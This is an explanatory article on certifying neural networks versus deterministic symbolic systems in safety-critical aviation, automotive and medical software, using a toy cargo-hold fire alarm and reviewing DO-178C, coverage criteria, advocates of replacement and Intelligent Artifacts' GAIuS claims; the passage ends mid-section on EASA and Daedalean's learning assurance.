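# Deterministic AI and Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems

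## What safety-critical certification asks of software

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable harm. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, pacemakers and chemical plant shutdown systems. Before such a system goes into service, a regulator or an independent assessor usually has to accept the evidence that it is safe enough. This is called certification, and its methods developed around software that people write line by line from stated requirements. With neural networks, a training program instead adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of data, and no engineer writes down the rules that result. Neural networks can also do jobs that engineers struggle to write out as rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image.

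Some vendors and engineers want neural networks kept out of aircraft, medicine and weapons, and offer deterministic, explainable systems instead. A regulator considering such a system has to decide what would count as safe enough, both for it and for the neural network it would replace. Calling a system "deterministic" or "explainable" does not settle that question. Certification already has fairly exact requirements, most of them older than this dispute, and the two kinds of system have trouble meeting different ones.

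### One alarm, built two ways

A fire alarm for an aircraft's cargo hold can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It has one sensor that measures temperature in degrees Celsius and another that measures smoke as a percentage of the sensor's range. Its specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, is that the alarm must sound if the temperature is above 80 or the smoke reading is above 50, and must otherwise stay silent. A programmer can implement this in five lines of code.

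```
alarm = off
if temperature > 80
   or smoke > 50:
       alarm = on
return alarm
```

A very small neural network can do nearly the same job. A neural network is a function made of layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, and training on data determines the weights. This one has two units. One subtracts 70 from the temperature, the other subtracts 40 from the smoke reading, and each turns a negative result into zero. If the two results add up to more than 10, the alarm sounds. At 90 degrees with smoke at 10, the sum is 20 + 0 and the alarm sounds. At 20 degrees with smoke at 70, the sum is 0 + 30 and the alarm also sounds. In a cool, clear hold, the sum is zero. But at 76 degrees with smoke at 46, the sum is 6 + 6 = 12, so the network sounds the alarm when the five lines would not.

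The five lines are a symbolic system, which computes with explicit symbols and rules that a person can read. The network is a connectionist system, which computes through many linked simple units (neural networks are the main kind). A trained network is also a statistical system. Its behaviour comes from a sample of data, so its accuracy on new cases is an estimate. Both alarms are deterministic, meaning that each gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. For example, the network will sound every time it is given 76 and 46.

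A model is transparent if people can read its full decision procedure. The five lines are transparent, and so is the toy network, because anyone can follow three numbers and an addition. A working network has thousands or millions of weights, which are long decimals rather than round numbers like the toy's 70, 40 and 10, and nobody can tell what the network will do by reading them.

At 76 and 46, the network's output violates the written specification. A fire engineer might still prefer it, since a hold that is fairly hot and fairly smoky may well be on fire. In that case the specification is mistaken, and the five lines reproduce the mistake. Certification has to catch both departures from the specification and mistakes in it.

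### From severity to a number

Civil aviation has the most fully developed certification scheme. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how its standards fit together. Engineers follow ARP4761A to list the aircraft's functions and assess what happens if each one fails. They use the results to design the systems under ARP4754B. DO-178C then covers each piece of software, and DO-254 covers each piece of complex electronics.

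The assessment depends on how severe a failure would be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives an acceptable average probability per flight hour for four of them. For the alarm, failing to sound during a fire and sounding when there is no fire are separate failure conditions, and they may fall into different classes. DO-178C has five matching assurance levels, which are also described in *DO-178C Guidance*, a page from the testing-tool maker Rapita Systems. Higher levels require the developer to satisfy more objectives.

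| Class | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, on the order of | DO-178C level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew overloaded | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
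| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | 0 |

The figure in the top row, one in a billion flight hours, came from a rough calculation. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s started from about one severe accident per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave the systems an allowance of one per ten million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved laborious, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, giving each 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole, and the FAA does not treat it as an accident-rate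 goal.

The FAA will not accept a computed probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the catastrophic failure can happen. A design also may not let a single failure cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that wrote the severity and probability terms into US regulation, restates the agency's long-standing refusal to accept single failures as "extremely improbable". The guidance allows narrow exceptions, for instance where a supposed failure is too physically implausible to take seriously.

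This arithmetic suits pumps and wires, which wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is present from the first flight but has no effect until a particular input triggers it, and nobody can fly a program for long enough to observe a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing, the traditional remedy, for simple systems. For complex ones, it may be impossible to determine all the states or impractical to run all the tests, so the guidance calls for development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and code, with more rigour where failure would do more harm. A Level A certificate therefore records that the developers took the most demanding set of precautions the industry has agreed on, not that anyone measured a failure rate below one in a billion hours.

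### What DO-178C makes developers do

The assurance level depends on the damage a failure could do. Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, bases it on the software's worst credible failure condition. Neither the program's length nor its use of a neural network matters at this step.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as an acceptable but not mandatory means of compliance. A company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. An applicant with an unusual technology, symbolic or neural, may propose an alternative but must persuade the FAA that it is good enough.

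Much of the work on the standard route is traceability, which means documenting links from each requirement to the code and tests that meet it, and back. Engineers follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, and backwards to find code that no requirement called for, which might do something unintended in flight. This is easy for the alarm. The requirement "above 80 degrees" links to line two, which links to a test at some temperature above 80, and each link can be followed back.

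Developers write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), by engineers from NASA, the FAA and industry, explains why both steps are necessary. Two programmers can meet the same requirement with different code. For example, a program that monitors a traffic light can read the red lamp directly, or it can infer red from green and yellow both being off. The tutorial treats the two versions as equivalent, but they give different results if every bulb fails. A tester who works from the requirement alone does not know which version is in the program.

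The tutorial covers DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and the FAA considers their levels consistent. Coverage requirements get stricter as the level rises, up to modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at Level A. A decision is the whole test inside an "if" statement, and a condition is one of its parts. MC/DC requires evidence that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the others stay fixed.

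The alarm's "if" statement has two conditions, temperature above 80 and smoke above 50. A test is "hot" if only the temperature is above its limit (90 degrees, smoke 10), "smoky" if only the smoke is (20 degrees, smoke 70), "both" if both are and "neither" if neither is. Going from "neither" to "hot" changes only the temperature condition and switches the alarm on, which shows that this condition can switch the alarm on by itself. Going from "neither" to "smoky" shows the same for smoke, so these three tests achieve MC/DC. The table lists them alongside the tests for the other measures, with a faulty program that would pass each set.

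| Coverage measure | Levels that require it | Enough tests for the alarm | A faulty program that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: every line runs | A, B, C | hot | Sounds all the time |
| Decision: the "if" comes out both true and false | A, B | hot, neither | Never reads the smoke sensor |
| MC/DC: each condition changes the outcome alone | A | hot, smoky, neither | Goes silent when the hold is both hot and smoky |
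| Multiple condition: every combination occurs | None | hot, smoky, both, neither | Uses 85 degrees as the limit, not 80 |

MC/DC is a compromise between thoroughness and the number of tests. A decision with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC generally needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report that five airborne units from 1995 contained just over 20,000 logical expressions. Most had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, MC/DC can take as few as 37 tests, while trying every combination takes about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

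The faulty program in the MC/DC row fails in the worst fire, when the hold is both hot and smoky. A test written from the specification should catch this, because the specification covers that case. DO-178B gives no credit for tests that developers derive from the code, because such tests check the program against itself and cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented. Coverage measures how thorough the tests were, not whether 80 degrees was the right limit.

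### Factories, cars and medicine

Outside aviation, the parent standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) outlines the standard's four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with a permitted range for the rate of dangerous failures. At SIL 4, a system in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours. As in aviation, the rate covers random hardware faults. Systematic faults, including software mistakes, need separate measures. Adding a second identical channel does not help much against them, because the same mistake is likely to affect both channels at once. Two channels of different design work better.

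Klüver and colleagues also note that what counts as a safe state differs between industries. A factory machine can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight or a pacemaker cannot, so shutting down whenever there is doubt may suit one industry and kill people in another.

They write that traditional functional safety requirements do not permit AI-based algorithms in safety circuits. The wording of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, is narrower. Its 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence" as a technique for fault correction, gives no recommendation either way at SIL 1, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. This strongly discourages the technique but does not ban it. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement. The entry does not single out neural networks, so a rule-based AI product that corrected faults would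 get the same rating, which weakens any vendor's claim that the standards already favour symbolic AI.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. It assigns levels from A to D according to how severe an injury would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. It also calls for traceability, and at level D it highly recommends MC/DC. For medical software, IEC 62304 uses three classes based on possible harm, from no injury up to death or serious injury, and requires more documentation for higher classes. European medical device law also requires programmable devices to be designed for repeatability, reliability and performance.

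### Process, behaviour and explanation

Most of these demands concern process: requirements, traceability, reviews, tests and coverage. A neural network has serious difficulty meeting them, as even the toy version shows. The number 80 in the specification appears nowhere in the network. The temperature limit comes from the 70 in one unit and the 10 in the final comparison, and changing that 10 also moves the smoke limit, so no single part of the network traces to "above 80 degrees". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi (Leonardo Helicopters), Fabre (Airbus Helicopters) and Cofer (Collins Aerospace), describes the same problem in full-size deep networks. It explains that people cannot interpret the weights, which limits any direct link from requirement to implementation.

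Coverage is also poor evidence that a neural network has been tested thoroughly. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100 per cent, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe. The toy network has one comparison, so two tests, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't, would give it full MC/DC without going near 76 degrees and 46 per cent smoke. The tests in the table also miss that point in the five-line program, but a reviewer can see from the code that nothing special happens there. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assessed whether the existing standards were compatible with machine learning and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own.

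Other demands concern behaviour, including the probability targets, the ban on catastrophic single failures and a rule about the cockpit. Section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness code (published in the eCFR) requires the operationally relevant behaviour of equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to let the crew intervene. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses almost identical wording, which appears with its *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Repeatability alone does not meet the requirement for predictable behaviour. If the manual gave the limits as 80 degrees and 50 per cent, the crew would not predict an alarm at 76 degrees and 46 per cent, however reliably the network produced one.

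The established standards require almost no explanation to the user. DO-178C has no objective requiring a program to explain its decisions to the person who relies on them. Its readable requirements, design documents and code are for developers and certification staff. Section 25.1309(c) requires that the crew get information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act on it. The FAA wants such indications to be "timely, obvious, clear, and unambiguous". A light marked CARGO FIRE can meet that standard without showing which sensor tripped or by how much. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) similarly aims for designs that cause fewer crew errors and help the crew detect and manage those that still occur. Pilots do need to understand their equipment, but they get most of that understanding from training and manuals before the flight.

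In its new guidance for machine learning, EASA explicitly asks for explanations suited to both engineers and end users such as pilots. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some medical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that fails this condition may still reach patients, but it has to go through the device regulator first.

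## The case for replacing neural networks with deterministic systems

Because traceability and structural coverage work badly on neural networks, some engineers are developing new tools for certifying them. Others have concluded that critical functions should go to a different kind of system. They include two academics, two biophysicists and three people who founded or co-founded companies that sell an alternative. Their arguments overlap, and together they run roughly as follows:

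1. People must be able to trace the decisions of a safety-critical system to their grounds.
2. The weights of a neural network do not correspond to its requirements.
3. Engineers therefore cannot locate a network's errors, or repair one without risking others.
4. Post-hoc explanations do not show how the network arrived at its output.
5. Critical functions therefore need another kind of system.

No single advocate sets out all five steps, and they disagree most about the conclusion.

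### Weights, faults and repairs

Eerke Boiten makes the points about weights and repairs most fully in *Does current AI represent a dead end?* (December 2024), an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing. Boiten is a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University. He spent the first 20 years of his research career on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to ensure that software meets an exact specification.

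Formal methods depend on what Boiten calls compositionality, which means that engineers can understand a whole system from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. One team can then build and verify a part, and another can reuse it knowing only its inputs and outputs. A large neural network has no such parts. Each neuron follows an exact formula, but the formulas and wiring explain little about what the whole network will do. Boiten calls such behaviour emergent and considers it almost the exact opposite of compositional.

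Engineers cannot test a neural network part by part because it has no separate parts. Test coverage is meaningless because every computation uses the entire network, a complaint Bezzecchi and colleagues also make about avionics. Engineers can therefore test only the whole system, and they can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. In Boiten's view, human supervision does not help much either, because a supervisor who wants to know whether an output is right has to work through the input data from scratch.

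When engineers find a fault, they usually retrain the network, which can change weights throughout it. Boiten argues that this rules out regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after a change to confirm that everything else still works. Engineers can still rerun the tests, but passing them gives little evidence of how the network handles other inputs.

The cargo-hold alarm shows how fixing one error can cause another. The toy network adds the degrees above 70 to the percentage points of smoke above 40, and sounds if the total is more than 10. Suppose an engineer wants to stop it sounding at 76 degrees and 46 per cent smoke, where the total is 12. The engineer raises the threshold from 10 to 12, which removes the false alarm. But at 81 degrees with hardly any smoke the total is 11, so the alarm now stays silent when the specification says it must sound. The earlier tests still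 pass because none of them uses a temperature near 81 degrees.

A better repair is to subtract 80 and 50 in the two units, instead of 70 and 40, and to sound the alarm on any total above zero. The network then meets the specification exactly. An engineer can find this repair because the toy network has three numbers and an obvious structure, but nobody can do the same by reading through millions of weights. So the premise about repairs is sound for large networks, but the cause is that people cannot read them, not that they use weighted sums. Any other learned system that people cannot read would have the same problem.

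Boiten mainly criticizes large networks, especially language models, and some of his arguments do not apply to a small network in an aircraft. For example, he points out that many current systems are stochastic, meaning that they can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer does not establish that the next will be correct. However, engineers can fix the weights of a runway detector and make it give the same output for the same image every time. Boiten also treats whole-system testing as the only way to verify a network, a view that researchers in formal verification dispute.

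### Explanations after the fact

Engineers who cannot read a network can use a second method to produce an account of its output. In *Certifiable AI* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, of the philosophy department at the University at Buffalo, argues that these post-hoc explanations do not explain anything. He reserves the word "explanation" for a causal understanding of how a model gets from input to output, as Maxwell's equations explain electromagnetic fields. He uses the weaker term "interpretation" for an equation or text that gives readers a subjective sense of what the model means. Landgrebe accepts that networks can sometimes be interpreted, and suggests measuring interpretations by whether different readers take the same meaning from them.

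One common technique imitates the network near a single input with a much simpler formula: a starting value plus a contribution from each feature. For the toy alarm at 90 degrees and 10 per cent smoke, the contributions would be 20 from temperature and 0 from smoke. This is correct, but a reader might conclude that the network ignores smoke, when at 20 degrees and 70 per cent smoke the contributions are 0 from temperature and 30 from smoke. Landgrebe objects that such formulas hold only in a narrow region around the chosen input and, in a real network, are only approximate even there.

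Researchers have also tried broader ways of examining networks. Some have made heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that contributed to the network's answer. In one case, the heatmaps showed that a network was recognising horses by notes printed on the pictures. When researchers moved the notes onto pictures of cars, the network classified the cars as horses. Other researchers have attached labels such as "river" or "water but not blue" to individual neurons. Landgrebe replies that the labelled neurons account for only a minor part of the result, and that the labels do not help predict what the network will do with a new image.

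In the horse example, heatmaps exposed a serious fault that people could then look for elsewhere, although they did not supply a causal model of the network. Landgrebe himself grants that interpretations can help people understand a network's limitations. This is useful to a safety engineer, but finding one fault is no evidence that there are no others.

Landgrebe's standard for explanation is also very demanding. He cites psychological research suggesting that people can understand only models with very few variables, which would disqualify a symbolic system with 50,000 rules as well as a neural network. He still accepts critical systems that are not fully explainable, and gives the jet aircraft as an example. Engineers understand some of its parts only approximately, but it is very safe because people specify it, test it and operate it within stated conditions. He thinks AI systems should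 be treated the same way, with deterministic logic as the last step so that engineers can test the final output against the specification. This argument weakens the premise about tracing decisions but not the one about post-hoc explanations. Cynthia Rudin, whom Landgrebe quotes, instead asks developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

### What the advocates would use instead

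The most unusual proposal is to use cellular automata. In *A white box solution to the black box problem of AI*, the biophysicists Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024) call neural networks black boxes because people cannot follow the causes of their decisions. They argue that much research on explainable AI is meant to make black boxes respectable rather than to open them.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a limited number of states. At every step, all the cells update at once by the same if-then rules, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours'. Each cell could represent, for example, a patch of a cargo hold that is unburnt, burning or burnt out. An unburnt cell catches fire if a neighbour is burning, and a burning cell burns out one step later. Applying these rules from a single burning cell simulates how the fire spreads, and anyone can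 trace why a given cell was burning at step nine.

The Kalmykovs want to derive the rules from the axioms of a general theory of the subject. They believe this would remove four obstacles that have held back symbolic AI: opaque mathematics, ambiguous words, the lack of a shared scheme of concepts, and the combinatorial explosion, in which there are too many options for a program to search. A cellular automaton avoids the search because each cell follows its rules. The Kalmykovs say the running time grows in proportion to the size of the system and the length of the rules.

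The Kalmykovs' precedent is their own work in ecology, where they used such models to test hypotheses about competition between species. The method suits that task because the modeller already knows the rules and wants to find out what follows from them. When a system has to find a runway in a camera image, the pixels are known, but nobody has a set of axioms for identifying a runway from them. The Kalmykovs say the general theory that an all-purpose system would need has yet to be developed.

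Readable rules do not guarantee predictable behaviour, either. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, a few short rules produce patterns that nobody can, in general, predict without running them. This is very close to what Boiten means by emergence, which he counts against neural networks.

William Tunstall-Pedoe's company, UnlikelyAI, sells systems in which symbolic reasoning directs the decisions, for use in areas such as insurance and finance. In *Breaking Through AI's Trust Ceiling*, the second of a pair of essays from 2026, he argues that neural networks have a permanent error rate because they are statistical approximations. Developers often give language models reliable tools, such as calculators and databases, but the model still chooses the tool, generates its input and interprets the result. Errors build up across steps, so if each of ten steps is right 99 per cent of the time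 and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 90 per cent of the time.

Tunstall-Pedoe takes seriously the objection that networks keep getting better and their error rate may fall until nobody cares about it. He replies that for serious work people also need to be able to tell when a system is wrong. His example is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system in which a neural network suggests constructions for a geometry problem and a symbolic engine derives every step of the proof. It may fail to find a proof, but any proof it finds is valid. His reply is a good one where a program can check the result, but it helps less with perception, since no program can check by logic alone that a patch of grey pixels is a runway.

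Ian Horrocks, a professor of computer science at Oxford, makes a related argument about driverless cars in TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge* (June 2026). He cites reports from London of a driverless car entering a taped-off crime scene and of cars repeatedly turning into a no-through road. In his view, the cars already perceive their surroundings well, and the harder problem is showing that their decisions are safe and legal, especially once liability passes from the driver to the manufacturer. If the traffic rules are explicit, engineers can trace a decision to the rule behind it and adapt the car to another country by editing the rules instead of retraining the whole system.

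Horrocks also has a commercial interest. He co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which makes software for this kind of reasoning. Samsung Electronics acquired the company in 2024, according to the University of Oxford. Computer Weekly reports that the company is working with Ignite by Forvia Hella, a car software venture, on an "explainable" AI service to help prove that driverless cars comply with road safety rules. In IT Brief UK, Horrocks calls traceability a key advantage of the technology. His crime-scene example also shows that the rules depend on perception, which he leaves to machine learning. A rule against driving through a police cordon works only if the car recognises the tape as a cordon.

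In fact, all of these advocates leave some room for neural networks.

| Advocate | What should control critical decisions | What neural networks could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Boiten | Systems that engineers can build and verify in parts | Limited jobs where something else reliably catches their errors |
| Landgrebe | Deterministic logic at the end of a chain of steps | Earlier steps in the chain |
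| Kalmykov and Kalmykov | Cellular automata | Make decisions under the control of the automata, in a future hybrid |
| Tunstall-Pedoe | Symbolic reasoning | Turn text, images and sound into structured data |
| Horrocks, in TechRadar | Written rules that check the car's manoeuvres | Perception and pattern recognition |

### GAIuS and the ExCITE criteria

Intelligent Artifacts, a New York company, goes further than any of them. The company states that GAIuS, its general-purpose learning system for defence, aerospace and other critical uses, contains no neural networks. Sevak Avakians, a physicist by background, has led the system's development since 2008. He founded the company in 2010, launched GAIuS commercially in 2016, and added a reasoning engine with his team in 2020. This history comes from the notes to PrOTect It All's *The Future of AI* (2024), a podcast episode in which Avakians discussed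 the limitations of neural networks and the importance of deterministic systems in critical industries. The notes call GAIuS "symbolic connectionist" but do not define the phrase. The phrase suggests a system of linked units that work with readable symbols instead of numerical weights.

The company has disclosed very little about how GAIuS works. When Intelligent Artifacts (2022) announced an Air Force contract that January, its chief operating officer, Mark Mackowiak, mentioned "symbolic processing and human-like pattern matching" and an open-source format that lets the system take in any type of data. Slashdot's *Intelligent Artifacts Description*, a vendor description, says the design comes from information theory and calls it "a true AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but gives no technical detail. Intelligent Artifacts (2021) said that users can trace a prediction back to specific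 original records and edit them.

Together, these remarks suggest that GAIuS stores past cases in symbolic form, matches new data against them and predicts from the matches. They omit most of what an assessor would need to know, such as how the system turns a camera image into symbols, when it counts two cases as a match, and what it does when matching cases disagree. The company's announcements do not cite a patent or technical paper that would fill these gaps, though one may exist.

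Intelligent Artifacts sums up its case in five criteria, which it calls ExCITE: explainable, computable, interpretable, traceable and editable. In *Intelligent Artifacts Demonstrates Safety-Critical Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning and Reasoning* (2022), Intelligent Artifacts and DDC-I expand "computable" to "computable and deterministic". The company has not published a test for any of the five, so outsiders cannot check whether GAIuS or a rival system meets them. It has described tracing and editing most concretely, and these two capabilities would answer the complaint that engineers cannot locate or repair a neural network's errors.

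How good an answer they are depends on the details. A third cargo-hold alarm, for example, might keep a list of past cases and copy the label of the case closest to the current readings. This example is invented, and GAIuS may work quite differently. Three of the alarm's records are as follows.

| Record | Temperature | Smoke | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 45 | Fire |
| B | 60 | 30 | No fire |
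| C | 95 | 20 | Fire |

At 76 degrees and 46 per cent smoke, the closest record is A, so the alarm sounds. An engineer who considers this a false alarm can see at once that A caused it, which no one could do as easily in a large network. After the engineer deletes A, the closest record is B, and the alarm stays silent, as the specification requires. But B is now also the closest record at 81 degrees and 45 per cent smoke, so the alarm misses a fire it would have caught before. The engineer easily found the cause of the error but could not repair it without creating another.

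The list of records is also like the network in that the requirement "above 80 degrees" does not appear in it. A system that learns from examples has this difficulty whether it stores the results as weights or as readable records, so the premise that weights correspond to no requirement may count against some of the proposed replacements too.

Part of the confusion comes from two meanings of "traceable". Nick Cianciolo, then chief executive of Intelligent Artifacts, said in April 2021 that tracing predictions back to source data is among the hardest parts of meeting aviation safety standards (Intelligent Artifacts, 2021). But DO-178C requires traceability from requirements to code and tests. A developer could probably provide this for the GAIuS engine, if it is ordinary software that engineers wrote from requirements, but could also provide it for the program that runs a neural network. In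 both cases, the behaviour that matters comes from what the system has learned, which tracing the code does not cover. The company appears to recognise this gap, since its announcement with DDC-I also offered tools for learning assurance, the European regulator's process for justifying confidence in a trained model through its data, training and testing.

### What the certification milestones cover

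The company's dealings with the US Air Force began before its certification project. In January 2021, Intelligent Artifacts (2021) announced a Phase I contract to research combining sensor data in command and control. Such contracts come from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which US government agencies fund research at small companies.

The certification work became public that April, when Intelligent Artifacts announced a partnership with ConsuNova, a consultancy that helps avionics companies through the approval process. They planned to develop a "cert-kit" for DO-178C so that aerospace companies could add GAIuS to products that need FAA approval. ConsuNova had already done a gap analysis comparing the technology with the standard, and Cianciolo reported that it had identified "a definitive path" to certification. He added that the company knew of no other machine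 learning technology that could satisfy current FAA safety standards. A gap analysis lists what a developer still has to do, so it could not establish that GAIuS already satisfied the standards.

The second Phase I contract, for airborne machine learning, came later the same month. Its goal was to begin third-party vetting of the software and create a plan for the kit. In January 2022 the company won a larger, Phase II contract to modernise how the Air Force builds mission data files for the F-35 fighter, including its library of threats. These awards are evidence that the Air Force thought the research worth paying for, but they are not safety approvals, and the F-35 contract had nothing to do with DO-178C.

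The furthest certification step came in September 2022, when Intelligent Artifacts announced in *Plug-and-Play Certifiable AI Solution Set to Demo in November* (2022) that it had received its first "stage of involvement" stamp and had made 70 per cent of the progress it needed for the second. Stages of involvement are points at which a certification authority, or someone acting for it, reviews a software project. The FAA usually has four, covering the plans, the development work, the verification and the final evidence. The first concerns how the developers intend to write, check and document the software, so a project can pass it before anyone has shown that the software works.

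ConsuNova, Intelligent Artifacts' partner in developing the kit, oversaw and approved the process. Its team included Designated Engineering Representatives, private engineers whom the FAA authorizes to review certain evidence on its behalf. Their involvement gives the review some weight, but the FAA itself did not determine that GAIuS is safe. The FAA approves software as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment, and Intelligent Artifacts still listed "an initial customer platform for certification" among its next steps.

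In November 2022, Intelligent Artifacts and DDC-I, which makes operating systems for avionics, announced a demonstration at a trade show in Atlanta. A GAIuS agent would run on DDC-I's operating system, Deos, in a virtual environment, using a robot to show object detection, recognition and navigation. The announcement came six days before the show opened, so it contains no results. The Level A verification it mentions applies to Deos, not to the GAIuS agent. An operating system verified to Level A can keep programs from interfering with one another and give each its share of processor time, but it does not make their answers correct. A neural network running on Deos would get the same protection.

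Later sources give less detail. In Intelligent Artifacts' *Brand Manifesto Unveiled for Creating the Trusted Intelligent Future of AI* (2023), Avakians described the product as transparent, fully auditable and "high-performing", but gave no figures. Neither that announcement nor the notes to the 2024 podcast mentions a second stage of involvement. None of the company's statements described here reports a completed certification, an error rate or an independent benchmark. A company that had certified the first AI component of its kind would have good reason to advertise it, so the lack of an announcement suggests that the process had not finished, though it does not rule out unpublished work for military customers.

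### From objection to replacement

Even if every complaint about neural networks is correct, other systems may not be able to do their job. The five-line fire alarm meets all the advocates' demands, but it only has to check two numbers against two limits. If the airline replaces the sensors with a camera, the programmer has to write rules for recognizing smoke in a picture, and nobody knows how to write ones that work reliably. Boiten acknowledges that the field turned to learning from examples because people had been unable to build explicit models of knowledge for image analysis. Tunstall-Pedoe likewise accepts that traditional symbolic software cannot handle language, images and sound by itself.

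If GAIuS can recognise objects in a video stream as well as a neural network can, without containing one and with every prediction open to inspection, the usual reason for tolerating neural networks disappears. Intelligent Artifacts claims that GAIuS can do this but has not published the scores, whereas the developers of some other transparent learning systems, such as Tsetlin machines, have published theirs.

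An advocate of replacement could respond that the absence of an alternative does not justify using a network. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to put the software in the aircraft, and if no system can meet the standard, people should go on doing the job. Boiten comes close to this when he writes that professional responsibility requires avoiding current AI in any serious application. The response is strong where people already do the job well, but weaker where they make fatal mistakes that a machine might prevent, as when a tired crew lines up with the wrong runway. In those cases, keeping the network out can also lead to accidents, and weighing these against the accidents the network might cause requires an estimate of how often it would be wrong and how much harm its errors would do. The argument for replacement includes no such estimate, because its premises concern how well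 people can inspect and repair a network, not how often it fails.

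## The case for certifying neural networks on their own terms

Engineers who want to certify neural networks start from the missing estimate of how often a network is wrong and under which conditions. They accept that nobody can interpret the weights. But they argue that for some jobs no system, interpretable or not, could supply the evidence traditionally required for certification, and that careful measurement can replace that evidence.

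Finding a runway in a camera image is one of these jobs. A specification can state the required result, such as locating the runway's corners to within a few pixels, but it cannot list every pattern of pixels that counts as a runway in haze, in low sun or with trees across one corner. Detecting pedestrians from a car poses the same problem, because they may be crouching, pushing a bicycle or half hidden by a van.

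Programmers wrote vision software by hand before deep learning. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, their report on a joint project between the FAA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, but they put the accuracy of hand-written runway detection far below what a landing system needs. Each line of such a program could be traced to a detailed written requirement, but those requirements would be guesses about what runways look like, and tracing code to them would not make them correct.

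According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, traceability is lost because a machine, rather than a person, produces the low-level design. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) concludes that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. Learning assurance therefore examines both. EASA's early aim, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), was to open the black box "as much as practicable".

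### Full coverage of an untrained network

Structural coverage has very little to measure in a network's program. Whatever the network's job, the code that runs it looks roughly like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit in the layer:
        total = bias + sum of (weight × input)
        output = the larger of total and 0
```

The code has two loops and a choice between a number and zero, so a single image can give full coverage. A runway detector and a pedestrian detector differ mostly in their weights, which are data, and coverage tools count only code. If an engineer replaced the trained weights with random numbers and ran the same image again, the coverage report would still show 100 per cent.

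The measure still misses faults if we treat each unit as a branch, "on" when its output is above zero and "off" otherwise. The toy fire alarm has two units and so four on-off patterns. Four tests reach all of them: 90 degrees with 10 per cent smoke, 20 degrees with 70, 90 with 70, and 20 with 10. The network gives the right answer each time, but it wrongly sounds the alarm at 76 degrees and 46 per cent smoke, where both units are on, as they were at 90 and 70. The fault depends on how far above zero the outputs are, which an on-off count doesn't record. A network with 1,000 units also has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 302 digits, so nobody could test them all.

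DO-178C still works for the ordinary software that resizes the image and runs the layers. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, who studied a network that identifies runway signs, likewise say that several key aspects of machine learning, but not all, are incompatible with existing design standards.

### A landing system and its data

EASA and Daedalean worked out a replacement in two joint projects between July 2019 and May 2021. Aircraft engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements running down the left side, from the aircraft to its systems to each piece of software, and verification running back up the right. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for data and training, making a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) defines the steps of the W and applies the ideas to a system that spots other aircraft. Daedalean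 then took its landing system through the process for the FAA.

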